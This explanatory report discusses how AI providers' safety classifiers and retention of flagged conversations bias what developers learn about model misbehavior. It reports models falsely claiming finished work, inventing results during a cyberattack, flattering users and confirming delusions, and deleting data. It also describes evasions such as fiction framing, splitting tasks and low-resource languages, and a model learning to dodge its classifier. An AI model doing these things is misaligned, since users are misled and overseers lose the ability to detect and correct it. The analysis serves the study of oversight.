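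The replay study later supplied some of the missing rates, though for newer models and possibly with different definitions. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 encouraged harmful dependence in 32 per 100,000 replies, compared with 13 for GPT-5.2. Replay had forecast 11 for GPT-5.4, so OpenAI would not have expected the increase. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in about five per 100,000 replies. That rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 76 per 100,000, because Anthropic counted whole conversations and used a broader category.

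### What user ratings show and hide

Users can rate answers in ChatGPT and Claude with a thumbs up or down. But people often like answers that agree with them, as OpenAI learned when it released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025.

An update to ChatGPT made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. One likely cause was the addition of users' ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, in combination, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

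User ratings then made the problem harder to notice. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and other reactions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

Like OpenAI's flags, the safety tests that could block a release in its review process were mostly about harm by malicious users. The company also tracked hallucinations and deception, but these usually didn't stop a launch. It has since promised to treat problems with the model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

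After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. The company began restoring the old version the next day. OpenAI doesn't specify which signals revealed the problem or whether anyone read stored conversations. The episode lasted only a few days, so an ordinary retention window would have covered it.

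#### A year of rated conversations

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar preference in more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate potential for any of the three harms. This was also true when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, and users often expressed regret in those conversations.

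Searching only the conversations with a thumbs down would therefore find many messages that users regretted sending, but miss many of the delusions Claude had confirmed. Users in the missed conversations evidently didn't dislike this behavior enough to mark it down, but the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable answer.

The researchers used rated conversations for this part of the study because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary chats. This let them look back over a year, which the engineer investigating January's false reports could not do. They found that potentially harmful conversations had become more common, rising sharply around June 2025.

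The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues could not say whether the models had caused it. The people who gave ratings might have changed. For instance, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users would have had less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of rated conversations. Users might also have grown more comfortable discussing their problems. A random sample of chats from each month would have removed the doubt about who gives ratings, but Anthropic had not kept ordinary chats for that long.

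#### Looking for users who become upset

Developers can also look for dissatisfaction in what users write. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to examine whether something ChatGPT had done might be responsible. As in the replay study, OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allowed this. Sheahan doesn't say whether these included flagged conversations.

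Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. Several hours later, after the user became frustrated, it admitted that it could not do the work. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and wrote code that removed entire rows.

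The method works somewhat like an enforcement flag, but it looks for signs that the model has failed the user, not that the user has broken a rule. It should catch many faults that enforcement flags miss. Sheahan reports that the reasoning models sometimes identified problems that users seemed not to have noticed. But the models searched only conversations in which the mood had deteriorated, so the method, like the feedback button, misses users who believe a false report. It could also miss someone whose delusions ChatGPT has just confirmed, because that person may become more cheerful.

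Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, so it isn't clear whether "twice as likely" means 2% instead of 1% or 40% instead of 20%. The study does show that the method can distinguish between models. Without being told what to look for, the reasoning models described GPT-5 as less warm than GPT-4o and as making fewer untrue statements, which matched public feedback and OpenAI's release notes.

OpenAI's researchers were looking for faults in the model, but their search also turned up possible misuse. One user asked ChatGPT to polish increasingly desperate messages asking another person for a gift card, which can be a sign of a romance scam. Sheahan notes that using such a message to mislead someone could lead to action against the user's account. Anthropic's investigators had similarly found a model behaving dishonestly while they were looking for hackers.

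### Logs of a company's own agents

Developers can keep more complete records when their own employees use an agent. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. They replayed sessions run with GPT-5.4 to estimate how its successor, GPT-5.5, would behave inside the company.

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because the agent may read files, change them and contact other services hundreds of times, and each result affects what it does next. If the researchers had let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could have caused the damage they were trying to predict.

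Another model therefore imitated the tools and made up plausible results. To make these more realistic, the researchers gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a separate model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had all of it, which is about the error rate expected from guessing.

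When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, they got rates of misbehavior close to those in the real sessions. This suggests the simulation was realistic enough to be useful. OpenAI reports that in this kind of testing, GPT-5.5 showed more misaligned behavior than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

A provider would find it difficult to replay customers' agent sessions, even if it could read every transcript. To replay the invoice agent's session, for example, it would need to know what was in the folder before the agent started deleting files. Even among its own employees' sessions, OpenAI could sample only from those for which it had the complete state of the code.

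When a developer discovers misbehavior, such as the three break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic reported in July 2026, it can search its agent logs for earlier cases. If the logs are complete, the search can include sessions that no monitor flagged at the time.

### What flags found and what they missed

Of the published studies, only Anthropic's espionage investigation began with accounts suspected of misuse. It found that Claude could be persuaded to help with a real cyberattack and that it made up results during the attack. The studies that used broad samples would probably have missed both failures. Williams and colleagues excluded API traffic and customers' Codex traffic and could not measure very rare events, while Sharma and colleagues removed users with malicious intent. Flags are therefore useful for finding rare and severe failures that occur when someone tries to misuse a model.

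Fabrication appears in both kinds of evidence. The espionage case shows that it can affect a long and serious operation. In the replay study, ChatGPT made statements that contradicted its own reasoning in about three of every 1,000 replies. Both findings are needed because the espionage case provides no rate and the replay study provides little evidence about agents that work for days.

The evidence for most other misbehavior comes from outside the flagged accounts. Broad samples showed how often models confirmed delusions, hid their uncertainty, falsely claimed to have finished a task or pretended to search the web. Searches for frustrated users turned up invented progress reports and a destructive macro. Sycophancy was hard to find even with ratings, because many users approved of it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have learned more from flagged chats than they have published.

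OpenAI's replay study and its search for frustrated users also excluded everyone who had opted out of training. If ChatGPT misinformed one of those users about how banks check identities, neither study could have found the error.

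## How does selective flagging distort the picture?

An opt-out removes a user's chats from a study whatever they contain, while a flag selects a conversation because of its content. Flagged conversations therefore differ from the rest in ways directly related to how the model behaved. This leads to selection bias, the error that arises when the cases researchers can examine differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. Invented figures can show how large this error can be.

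### From the traffic to the archive

In the invented set of 1,000,000 conversations, the provider's classifier flags 10,000. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2,000 of the 1,000,000. In 200 of these, a user presses the model for harmful help and it gives in, although its developer trained it to refuse. In the other 1,800, it falsely reports that it has finished its work. The provider built the classifier to catch users who break the rules, so the classifier flags 50 conversations of the first kind and only 10 of the second.

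| | All conversations | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to pressure for harmful help | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Falsely reports finished work | 1,800 | 10 | 0.56% |
| Any misbehavior | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

If the provider keeps only the flagged conversations, its archive holds 60 of the 2,000 cases of misbehavior, or 3%. Someone who reads the whole archive finds misbehavior in 0.6% of its conversations, three times the true rate of 0.2%. She also finds five cases of giving in for every false report, although across all 2,000 cases there were nine false reports for every case of giving in.

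A short formula explains both errors. Let M mean that the model misbehaved in a conversation and F that the conversation has a flag. P(M) is then the true rate of misbehavior, and P(M|F) is the rate among flagged conversations. There are two ways to work out the share of all conversations that have both properties. One can take the misbehaving conversations and multiply by the share of them with flags, which gives P(F|M) × P(M). Or one can take the flagged conversations and multiply by the share with misbehavior, which gives P(M|F) × P(F). The two products must be equal, and dividing both by P(F) gives Bayes' theorem:

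P(M|F) = P(F|M) × P(M) ÷ P(F)

With the figures from the table, this is 0.03 × 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

The misbehavior rate in the archive is the true rate multiplied by P(F|M) ÷ P(F), which is 3 here. This factor equals 1 only if conversations with misbehavior are exactly as likely to be flagged as other conversations. A provider could guarantee that by flagging at random, but then the flags would be useless for enforcement.

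Each kind of misbehavior has its own factor. For giving in, it is 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25, so a true rate of 0.02% becomes 0.5% in the archive. For false reports, it is about 0.56, so a true rate of 0.18% becomes 0.1%. The archive's overall rate can match the true rate by accident. If the classifier had flagged 18 cases of giving in and two false reports, the archive would have shown the correct overall rate of 0.2%, but with nine cases of giving in for every false report.

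The developer normally can't calculate these factors. By reading the conversations it flagged, it can learn that 60 in a million conversations have both a flag and misbehavior. But this would be true if the model misbehaved in 2,000 of those million conversations and the flags caught 3% of the cases, or if it misbehaved in 75 and the flags caught 80%. The developer can't determine from the archive which of these happened.

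### When the classifier changes

Now suppose the provider improves its classifier so that it catches twice as much misbehavior of each kind, while the model's behavior stays the same. The archive then contains 120 cases instead of 60, and the apparent rate rises from 0.6% to about 1.2%. An engineer who saw this increase might waste time looking for a fault in the latest model update.

The table shows this change and three others. In the third row, the classifier makes fewer false flags, as OpenAI's new image classifier did in early tests. In the last two rows, the model changes and the classifier is the original one.

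| What changes | True rate | Rate in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| Flags catch twice as much misbehavior | 0.20% | 1.2% |
| Total flags fall from 10,000 to 5,200 | 0.20% | about 1% |
| The model makes half as many false reports | 0.11% | 0.55% |
| The model gives in half as often but makes twice as many false reports | 0.37% | 0.45% |

In the fourth row, engineers fix the false reports and cut misbehavior almost in half, but the archive hardly changes. In the last row, misbehavior nearly doubles, yet someone judging by the archive would conclude that it had fallen by a quarter.

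Providers sometimes change their classifiers and thresholds, but a developer that still had all the text could correct for this by running one classifier over every month. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the public collection that OpenAI later used for its replay study, did this with ChatGPT conversations from 2023. It found that the share of toxic replies dropped sharply after June and attributed this mainly to a model update on 27 June. That explanation may be wrong, since users could have changed too, but a change in the classifier can't explain the drop.

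### Patients who never had a biopsy

Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem for decades. A definitive test for a disease, such as a biopsy, is often unpleasant or risky, so doctors mostly give it to patients whose screening test was abnormal. Judging the screening test only by the patients who had a biopsy leads to verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on this bias.

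*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of cancer screening. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have a normal scan, but 40 of them have a biopsy anyway, which finds cancer in five. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan therefore detects 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%.

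But those 40 patients represent 400, and if the rest have cancer at the same rate, the scan missed 50 cancers, not five. By the same reasoning, the 100 patients with abnormal scans include about 67 with cancer. The scan then detected 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of only 57%. Begg and Greenes proposed this correction, which assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy.

For a chatbot, the classifier corresponds to the scan and a careful reading of the conversation corresponds to the biopsy. If the provider's staff read only flagged conversations, all 60 cases of misbehavior they find will be flagged, so the classifier will seem to have a recall of 100%, when the true figure is 3%. The correction requires reading at least some unflagged conversations, and preferably many, because in a small sample a single case can change the result substantially. In the cancer example, finding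 one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 patients would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%.

Selective flagging distorts precision less. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011), the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if only the test result determines who gets the definitive test. Someone who reads all 10,000 flagged conversations, or a random sample of them, therefore gets an accurate figure for how many contain misbehavior. This no longer holds if something besides the flag influences which flagged conversations people read. On Azure, for example, human reviewers get the exchanges that the AI reviewer could not settle, so the share of flags they confirm describes those doubtful cases, not all the flagged ones.

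De Groot and colleagues also warn against using different definitive tests for different patients. In a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, patients who tested positive were due for an X-ray, while researchers phoned those who tested negative about a week later. A phone call can miss a small fracture that an X-ray would show, so the elbow test looked better at ruling out fractures than it was. A developer would make a similar mistake if it had people read the flagged conversations and an automated grader score the rest, then compared the rates of misbehavior in the two groups.

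Researchers can easily overlook verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and an earlier review in which 26% of 145 studies had a bias their authors had not recognized.

### Testing a new detector on old flags

If the engineer who noticed false reports of success in April built a detector for them and tested it on the archive, she would face the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, explains it with judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. Researchers can see whether a released defendant came to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. This makes it hard to evaluate a program that recommends different decisions, because the outcomes are missing for defendants the program would release but the judge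 jailed.

The problem is common in medicine and lending, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists social media content moderation among the fields where it occurs. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says it arises because the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

Suppose the engineer's detector finds nine of the archive's ten false reports of finished work. That 90% recall may not hold for other false reports, because the old classifier flagged these ten conversations for some other reason. Perhaps the tasks involved network security and it mistook them for hacking. Her detector might find 90% of false reports about firewalls but only 20% of those about spreadsheets, and she can't check because the provider has deleted the other 1,790 cases. She also can't show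 that her detector is better than the old classifier. The old classifier flagged every conversation in the archive, so its recall on this test is 100%, which hers can at best equal.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) shows what researchers can learn when a dataset includes unflagged conversations. The researchers collected a million conversations from a website where people could try 25 different models. They chose 110 messages, most of them toxic, that OpenAI's moderation classifier had not flagged, and tested a newer version of the classifier on them. It scored 0.36 on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. The test was small and somewhat unfair to OpenAI's classifier, since it consisted mostly of messages the older version had missed. Still, a provider that had kept only flagged messages could not have learned that the two versions shared weaknesses.

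Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around the missing outcomes by using differences in strictness between judges. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would jail, so researchers can observe what happens to them. A provider that applies one classifier with one threshold to all its users has no comparable differences in strictness to use.

### Hostile users and polite ones

Selection by flags can also give a false impression of why a model misbehaves. In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson described how two unrelated diseases can appear linked among hospital patients, an effect now called Berkson's paradox. A patient who doesn't have diabetes must be in the hospital for some other reason, such as an inflamed gallbladder. In the hospital, people without diabetes are therefore more likely to have gallbladder trouble than people with it, even if the two conditions are unrelated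 in the wider population.

In a similar example, an archive of flagged conversations takes the place of the hospital. For simplicity, the provider flags every conversation in which the user is hostile or the model writes something abusive, and no others. Of 1,000,000 conversations, 10,000 have a hostile user, and the model becomes abusive in 50 of these, or 0.5%. It also becomes abusive in 990 of the 990,000 conversations with polite users, or 0.1%. Hostile users are therefore five times as likely as polite users to get an abusive reply.

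The archive suggests the opposite. It contains all 10,000 conversations with hostile users, and the model is abusive in 0.5% of them. It contains only 990 conversations with polite users, and the model is abusive in all of them, because the provider flagged them for that abuse. An analyst who had only the archive might conclude that the model is far more abusive to polite users than to hostile ones. If she therefore put less effort into training the model to respond civilly to hostile users, its behavior would get worse.

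Selective testing caused a similar distortion early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Tests went mainly to severely ill people and to health care workers, who were tested often because of their jobs. Among people with test results, health care workers were therefore less often severely ill than everyone else, which made their work seem protective, as *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* recounts. According to *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, this kind of selection can create an association that doesn't exist in the population, and can weaken, inflate or reverse one that does.

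Real flags don't follow such a simple rule, so the effect will usually be milder. In the running example, 1,500 conversations break the usage policy, and the classifier flags 1,200 of them. If those 1,500 include all 200 cases in which the model gave in to pressure and none of the false reports, the model misbehaves about 74 times as often in the full traffic when the user is breaking the rules as when the user is not. In the archive, the ratio is only about 37. The analyst would correctly see that misbehavior is more common with rule-breaking users, but she would underestimate the ratio by half.

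### What existing classifiers catch

The figures so far are invented, but researchers have measured how unevenly real classifiers catch harmful content. Most of these measurements don't concern model misbehavior directly, but they show which conversations are likely to be over- or underrepresented in an archive.

In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was in a random sample of consumer conversations. Anthropic then grouped the conversations by topic and compared each group's average rating with the share its safety classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

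The classifiers flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They wrongly flagged people asking for résumé help, people asking security-related programming questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does. An archive from that period would contain too many job applicants and too few role-players. The shortage of role-play matters for studying the model because a long role-play is one way to get a model to drop its refusals. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so some of the disagreement between Claude and the classifiers may come from errors in the ratings.

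The choice of classifier also makes a large difference to which messages are flagged. *WildChat* applied both OpenAI's moderation classifier and the openly available Detoxify to the same user messages. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of the messages and OpenAI's classifier 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. If every flagged message was toxic, OpenAI's classifier caught 58% of the toxic messages and Detoxify 78%, or less if both missed some.

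A developer comparing models could therefore reach opposite conclusions with different classifiers. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the same two classifiers on 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of those from xAI's Grok, while OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.1% of Claude's and 6.3% of Grok's. These figures are rough because the sample contained only 946 conversations with Claude and Detoxify scored only the languages it supports.

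Most of the flagged material in both public collections involves sexual content. It accounts for 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged in *WildChat* and appears in 62% of the flagged conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Self-harm appears in fewer than 2% of the flagged *LMSYS-Chat-1M* conversations. The websites that collected this data did not require users to register, which may have attracted people with something to hide, so a commercial provider's flags probably cover a wider range. Neither collection's classifier has a category for a model falsely reporting that it finished a task.

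### Languages and long sessions

Classifiers can also perform differently in different languages. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares how well several of them recognize prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to a model inside other text. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 66% of the attacks in English and 53% in Russian. Suppose a provider's model gave in to pressure in 100 conversations in each language, and the provider's classifier caught them at those same rates. The archive would contain 66 English cases and 53 Russian ones, so the model would seem to give in about 25% more often in English.

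Several other classifiers in the comparison did as well in Russian as in English, or better, though the results are comparable only if the two sets of attacks were equally difficult. Developers have also extended their classifiers to many more languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that one now covers 119, but that developers rely heavily on machine translations of English examples to train such systems. A classifier trained that way may recognize a translated English threat but miss one that depends on local slang or history.

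The model's behavior may also vary by language, which makes the archive harder to interpret. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers translated unsafe prompts into languages with little training data. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Newer evidence is more mixed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in languages with few resources. If a model complies with unsafe prompts more often in one language and the classifier also misses more of those cases, the two differences can cancel out, and the archive will show no sign of a problem.

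Long conversations are harder to judge than single exchanges. In *MUSE* (2026), researchers attacked models with harmful requests and used both a safety classifier and a general-purpose model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether the replies were harmful. Their verdicts matched in 98.3% of cases for single-message attacks, but in only 62.1% for attacks over several turns. Most mismatches involved replies that partly complied, often by presenting the harmful content as fiction. When the researchers counted partial compliance as harmful, agreement on the longer attacks rose to 77.9%. Mara's conversation about her villain is long and involves fiction, so it is the kind such judges tend to disagree about.

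The experiment used chats rather than agent sessions, which can run to hundreds of steps. That length could make flags both more frequent and less accurate. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a false flag, independently of the others, a session of 500 steps would get one about 5% of the time. An archive could then contain many agent sessions that were flagged for reasons unrelated to what the agent did wrong. The invoice agent's false report might be preserved only by chance, because a command hundreds of steps away caused a flag.

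### Hostile prompts that the model refuses

A developer may want to know how often its model refuses when a user asks for harmful help. The archive contains many such requests, but providers can flag an attempt whether or not it succeeds, so the archive mixes cases where the model refused with cases where it complied.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* separates the two by counting conversations with flagged messages from the user and conversations with flagged replies from the model.

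| Model | Flagged user messages | Flagged replies | Replies as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 831 | 53 | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 368 | 109 | 30% |
| Vicuna-13B | 15,925 | 13,463 | 85% |

Counting every conversation with a flagged user message as evidence against the model would make Llama-2-13B-chat look far worse than it was. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes a related difficulty in ToxicChat, another collection of real conversations. ToxicChat labels toxic content and attempts to trick the model separately. When researchers merge these labels into a single verdict of safe or unsafe, disagreements arise, especially over attempts that the model refused. If a provider's reviewers can only mark a conversation as "violation" or "no violation", they create the same ambiguity for anyone who later studies the model.

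Even a developer that records refusals separately can get the wrong rate of compliance. In the running example, the model complied with 200 of the 1,500 users who broke the rules, or 13%. In the archive, it complied with 50 of 1,200, or 4%, which makes the model look much more resistant than it was. This happens because the classifier flagged 88% of the attempts that failed but only 25% of those that worked. These numbers are invented, but such a gap is plausible because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the classifier. For instance, the small tasks that got the Claude Code hackers past the model's training would also have been hard to flag one at a time.

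If a provider's classifier mainly scores outputs, the bias could run in the opposite direction. Working ransomware is easier to recognize than a disguised request for it, so the classifier might flag most of the model's failures but few of its refusals. The developer would then overestimate how often its model complied with harmful requests.

### Customers and months that are missing

The archive normally has no text from business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whatever the model did. Anthropic's safety investigations with Clio, for example, excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations with ZDR agreements. Suppose customers like these, who use agents heavily, account for 200,000 of the 1,000,000 conversations and 1,200 of the 1,800 false reports. Even if the provider kept and read every other conversation, instead of only the flagged ones, it would find 600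 false reports in 800,000 conversations, a rate of 0.075% rather than the true 0.18%.

Unequal retention distorts comparisons over time. Suppose a provider deletes most text within 30 days but keeps flagged conversations for up to two years. If it handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, then at the end of the year it has all of December's but only the 10,000 flagged ones from each earlier month. A chart of the monthly misbehavior rate in all stored conversations would show 0.6% from January to November and 0.2% in December. The model would seem to have improved by two-thirds in December, although its behavior had not changed. A chart drawn at the end of the following January would show the same improvement in January instead.

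This distortion is smaller in consumer chat histories, which last until users delete them. If users deleted half of their unflagged chats at random over a year, flagged chats would make up only 2% of what remained, and the rate of misbehavior would hardly change. But people don't delete chats at random, since someone who regrets confiding in a chatbot has more reason to delete the conversation than someone who asked for a recipe.

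### What flagged conversations can prove

Flagged conversations are better than a random sample for studying rare and serious cases because they contain many more of them. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about two in which the model gave in to pressure for harmful help, while the archive, which is the same size, contains 50. An engineer who wants to understand how users get the model to give in can look for common tactics in those 50 and try them on the next version.

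Flagging's advantage over random sampling grows as the events become rarer. Suppose the model gives substantial help with a real attack in only five of the 1,000,000 conversations. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. If flags catch such cases 25% of the time, the archive has a 76% chance of including at least one. The provider would have to read 250,000 randomly chosen conversations to do as well. Tools that summarize broad patterns don't reliably find such rare cases either. Anthropic's researchers say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it identifies only patterns that recur across many conversations.

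A developer needs only one genuine case to prove that a behavior occurs. Anthropic could establish that Claude invents results during a real cyberattack without knowing how often it does so. Selection bias doesn't weaken that finding, because an unrepresentative case still happened. The reviewer does have to interpret the transcript correctly. To identify a false report of finished work, for example, the reviewer must see what the agent did as well as what it claimed.

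The archive also sets a minimum for the true rate. If reviewers confirm 60 cases and the provider handled 1,000,000 conversations, the model misbehaved in at least 0.006% of them, no matter how the provider chose which ones to flag. This minimum is far below the true 0.2%, but it may be enough to justify action when the behavior is dangerous.

Finding no cases is much harder to interpret, because what it means depends on how well the flags catch the fault in question. At the recall in the running example, there is a 57% chance that the archive would contain none of 100 false reports of finished work. But if flags caught 80% of the cases in which the model gave substantial help with an attack, and caught each one independently, the chance of missing all five would be about 1 in 3,000.

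## What changes when flagged conversations are also used for training?

Training on flagged conversations, unlike just reading them, changes the model, which affects later conversations and what the archive will contain. A provider can use flagged conversations to retrain the safety classifier, which produces the flags, or the chat model, which writes the answers. These uses have different side effects, but policies often permit both in a single phrase.

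### Which model the clauses cover

Anthropic's consumer terms for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, effective 28 September 2025, allow "model training" on flagged material even if the user has opted out of training. The stated purposes of detection and enforcement suggest that the model being trained is a classifier, but safety research could just as well involve training an experimental version of Claude.

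According to ConductAtlas, both 2026 versions of Anthropic's privacy policy also say that Anthropic uses flagged content to train its "trust and safety internal classification and generative models". In July, Anthropic widened this passage, which had covered possible policy violations, to include content flagged as harmful. A harmful answer to an innocent question would now qualify, even though the user did nothing to provoke it.

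The table shows what each text allows when a user has opted out, a classifier has flagged the chat and the user has sent no feedback.

| Text | Training a safety classifier | Training the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, help page, copy of June 2026 | Yes | Unclear; names only models for the Safeguards team |
| Anthropic, European consumer terms, September 2025 | Yes | Yes, at least for safety research |
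| ConductAtlas' copy of Anthropic's privacy policy, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, on a broad reading of "model improvement" |
| Anthropic, model training notice, copy of December 2026 | Yes | Yes, at any stage |
| OpenAI, training page, copy of August 2026 | Not addressed | No |
| Google, Gemini privacy pages, July 2026 | Probably, as a protective use | No |

### A classifier that learns from its own flags

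Suppose the 1,500 violations in the running example consist of 1,250 direct requests for harmful help and 250 requests disguised as fiction. The classifier catches 1,175 of the direct requests but only 25 of the disguised ones. Reviewers read all 10,000 flagged conversations and mark each one as a violation or a mistake. The provider retrains the classifier on these labels and repeats the process a month later with similar traffic.

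The labels contain a lot of information about false flags and direct requests, but very little about disguised requests. We can therefore assume that each round halves the false flags and catches 25 more direct requests, but doesn't improve detection of disguised requests.

| | At the start | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests caught, of 1,250 | 1,175 | 1,200 | 1,225 |
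| Disguised requests caught, of 250 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| False flags | 8,800 | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| Precision | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| Recall | 80% | 82% | 83% |

The provider sees precision triple. It can't see that recall has barely moved, because nobody reads the conversations without flags.

Users may also adapt. If 100 of the people making direct requests switch to fiction, the retrained classifier catches 98% of the remaining 1,150 direct requests and 10% of the 350 disguised ones. Its recall falls to 77%, lower than before any retraining, while its precision stays at about 35%.

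The provider could make matters worse by using unflagged conversations as examples of harmless ones. The 225 disguised requests that the classifier missed would then enter the training data labeled "harmless", compared with 25 labeled "violation". The classifier would learn that such requests are usually harmless.

### Why the police keep going back

Police departments can run into the same problem when software tells them where to patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyzed it using an imaginary precinct with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime recorded in A and a black ball for every crime recorded in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of that color.

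Let n be the number of balls for an area and λ the chance of discovering a crime on a visit. The chance that the next new ball is red is then

n(A) × λ(A) ÷ [n(A) × λ(A) + n(B) × λ(B)]

To reflect crime alone, the chance that a new ball is red would have to be λ(A) ÷ [λ(A) + λ(B)]. It also depends on the ball counts because the officer can discover crimes only where he is sent, and that is decided using earlier records. If the urn starts with 90 red and 10 black balls and crime is equally common in both areas, nine out of ten new balls will on average be red. The new records seem to confirm the old ones, although they contain no evidence that A has more crime.

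A small real difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. If a visit has a 10% chance of revealing a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer will eventually spend all his time in the area with the higher chance. They also ran a simulation using crime records and estimated drug use from Oakland, California. Based on the estimates, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to one of two areas, but the simulated police ended up sending all of them there.

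Including crimes reported by residents reduces the error because these reports don't depend on where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols. That is close to the right share, but the calculation assumes residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen.

A classifier's flags resemble patrols because they determine where reviewers look. The problem is worse with a fixed threshold, because conversations that score below it are never reviewed, whereas the officer's random draw always gives him some chance of visiting the neglected area. Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding more of the crimes discovered in heavily patrolled areas, but a provider can't use this method to correct for conversations that reviewers never see.

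In other respects the analogy overstates how inevitable the loop is. The urn only counts crimes, whereas a classifier can apply what it has learned from one disguise to another. Reviewers can also add examples from user reports, news stories and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic says it stress-tests its models and trains on some data it generates itself. A few hundred disguised requests written by a red team might improve the classifier more than the 25 it caught.

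These outside examples help only if they resemble the violations that the classifier misses. Red-teamers can only write the attacks they think of. If nobody on the team speaks Tagalog, their examples won't help the classifier much in catching disguised requests in Tagalog.

### Repairing the model only where the fault was seen

Training the chat model on flagged conversations has a similar weakness. In the running example, the model gives in to pressure for harmful help 200 times, and the classifier flags 50 of these cases. Suppose that in 60 of the 200 cases, the user repeats a direct request until the model complies, and in the other 140, the user disguises the request as fiction. The developer trains the model to refuse in the 50 flagged cases. Afterward, the model gives in to repeated requests a fifth as often, but it gives in to requests disguised as fiction as often as before.

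| | All cases before | Flagged before | All cases after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated direct request | 60 | 45 | 12 | 9 |
| Request disguised as fiction | 140 | 5 | 140 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 152 | 14 |

Training on flagged conversations reduces flagged cases by 72% but misbehavior by only 24%. The number of false reports of finished work may stay close to 1,800, because the developer had only 10 of them to train on.

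If the developer also used the classifier's scores to train the model to avoid high-scoring answers, the training wouldn't correct harmful answers that score low. In the worst case, the model would learn to give the same help in a form that the classifier doesn't recognize, and the archive would look cleaner because the misbehavior had become harder to find.

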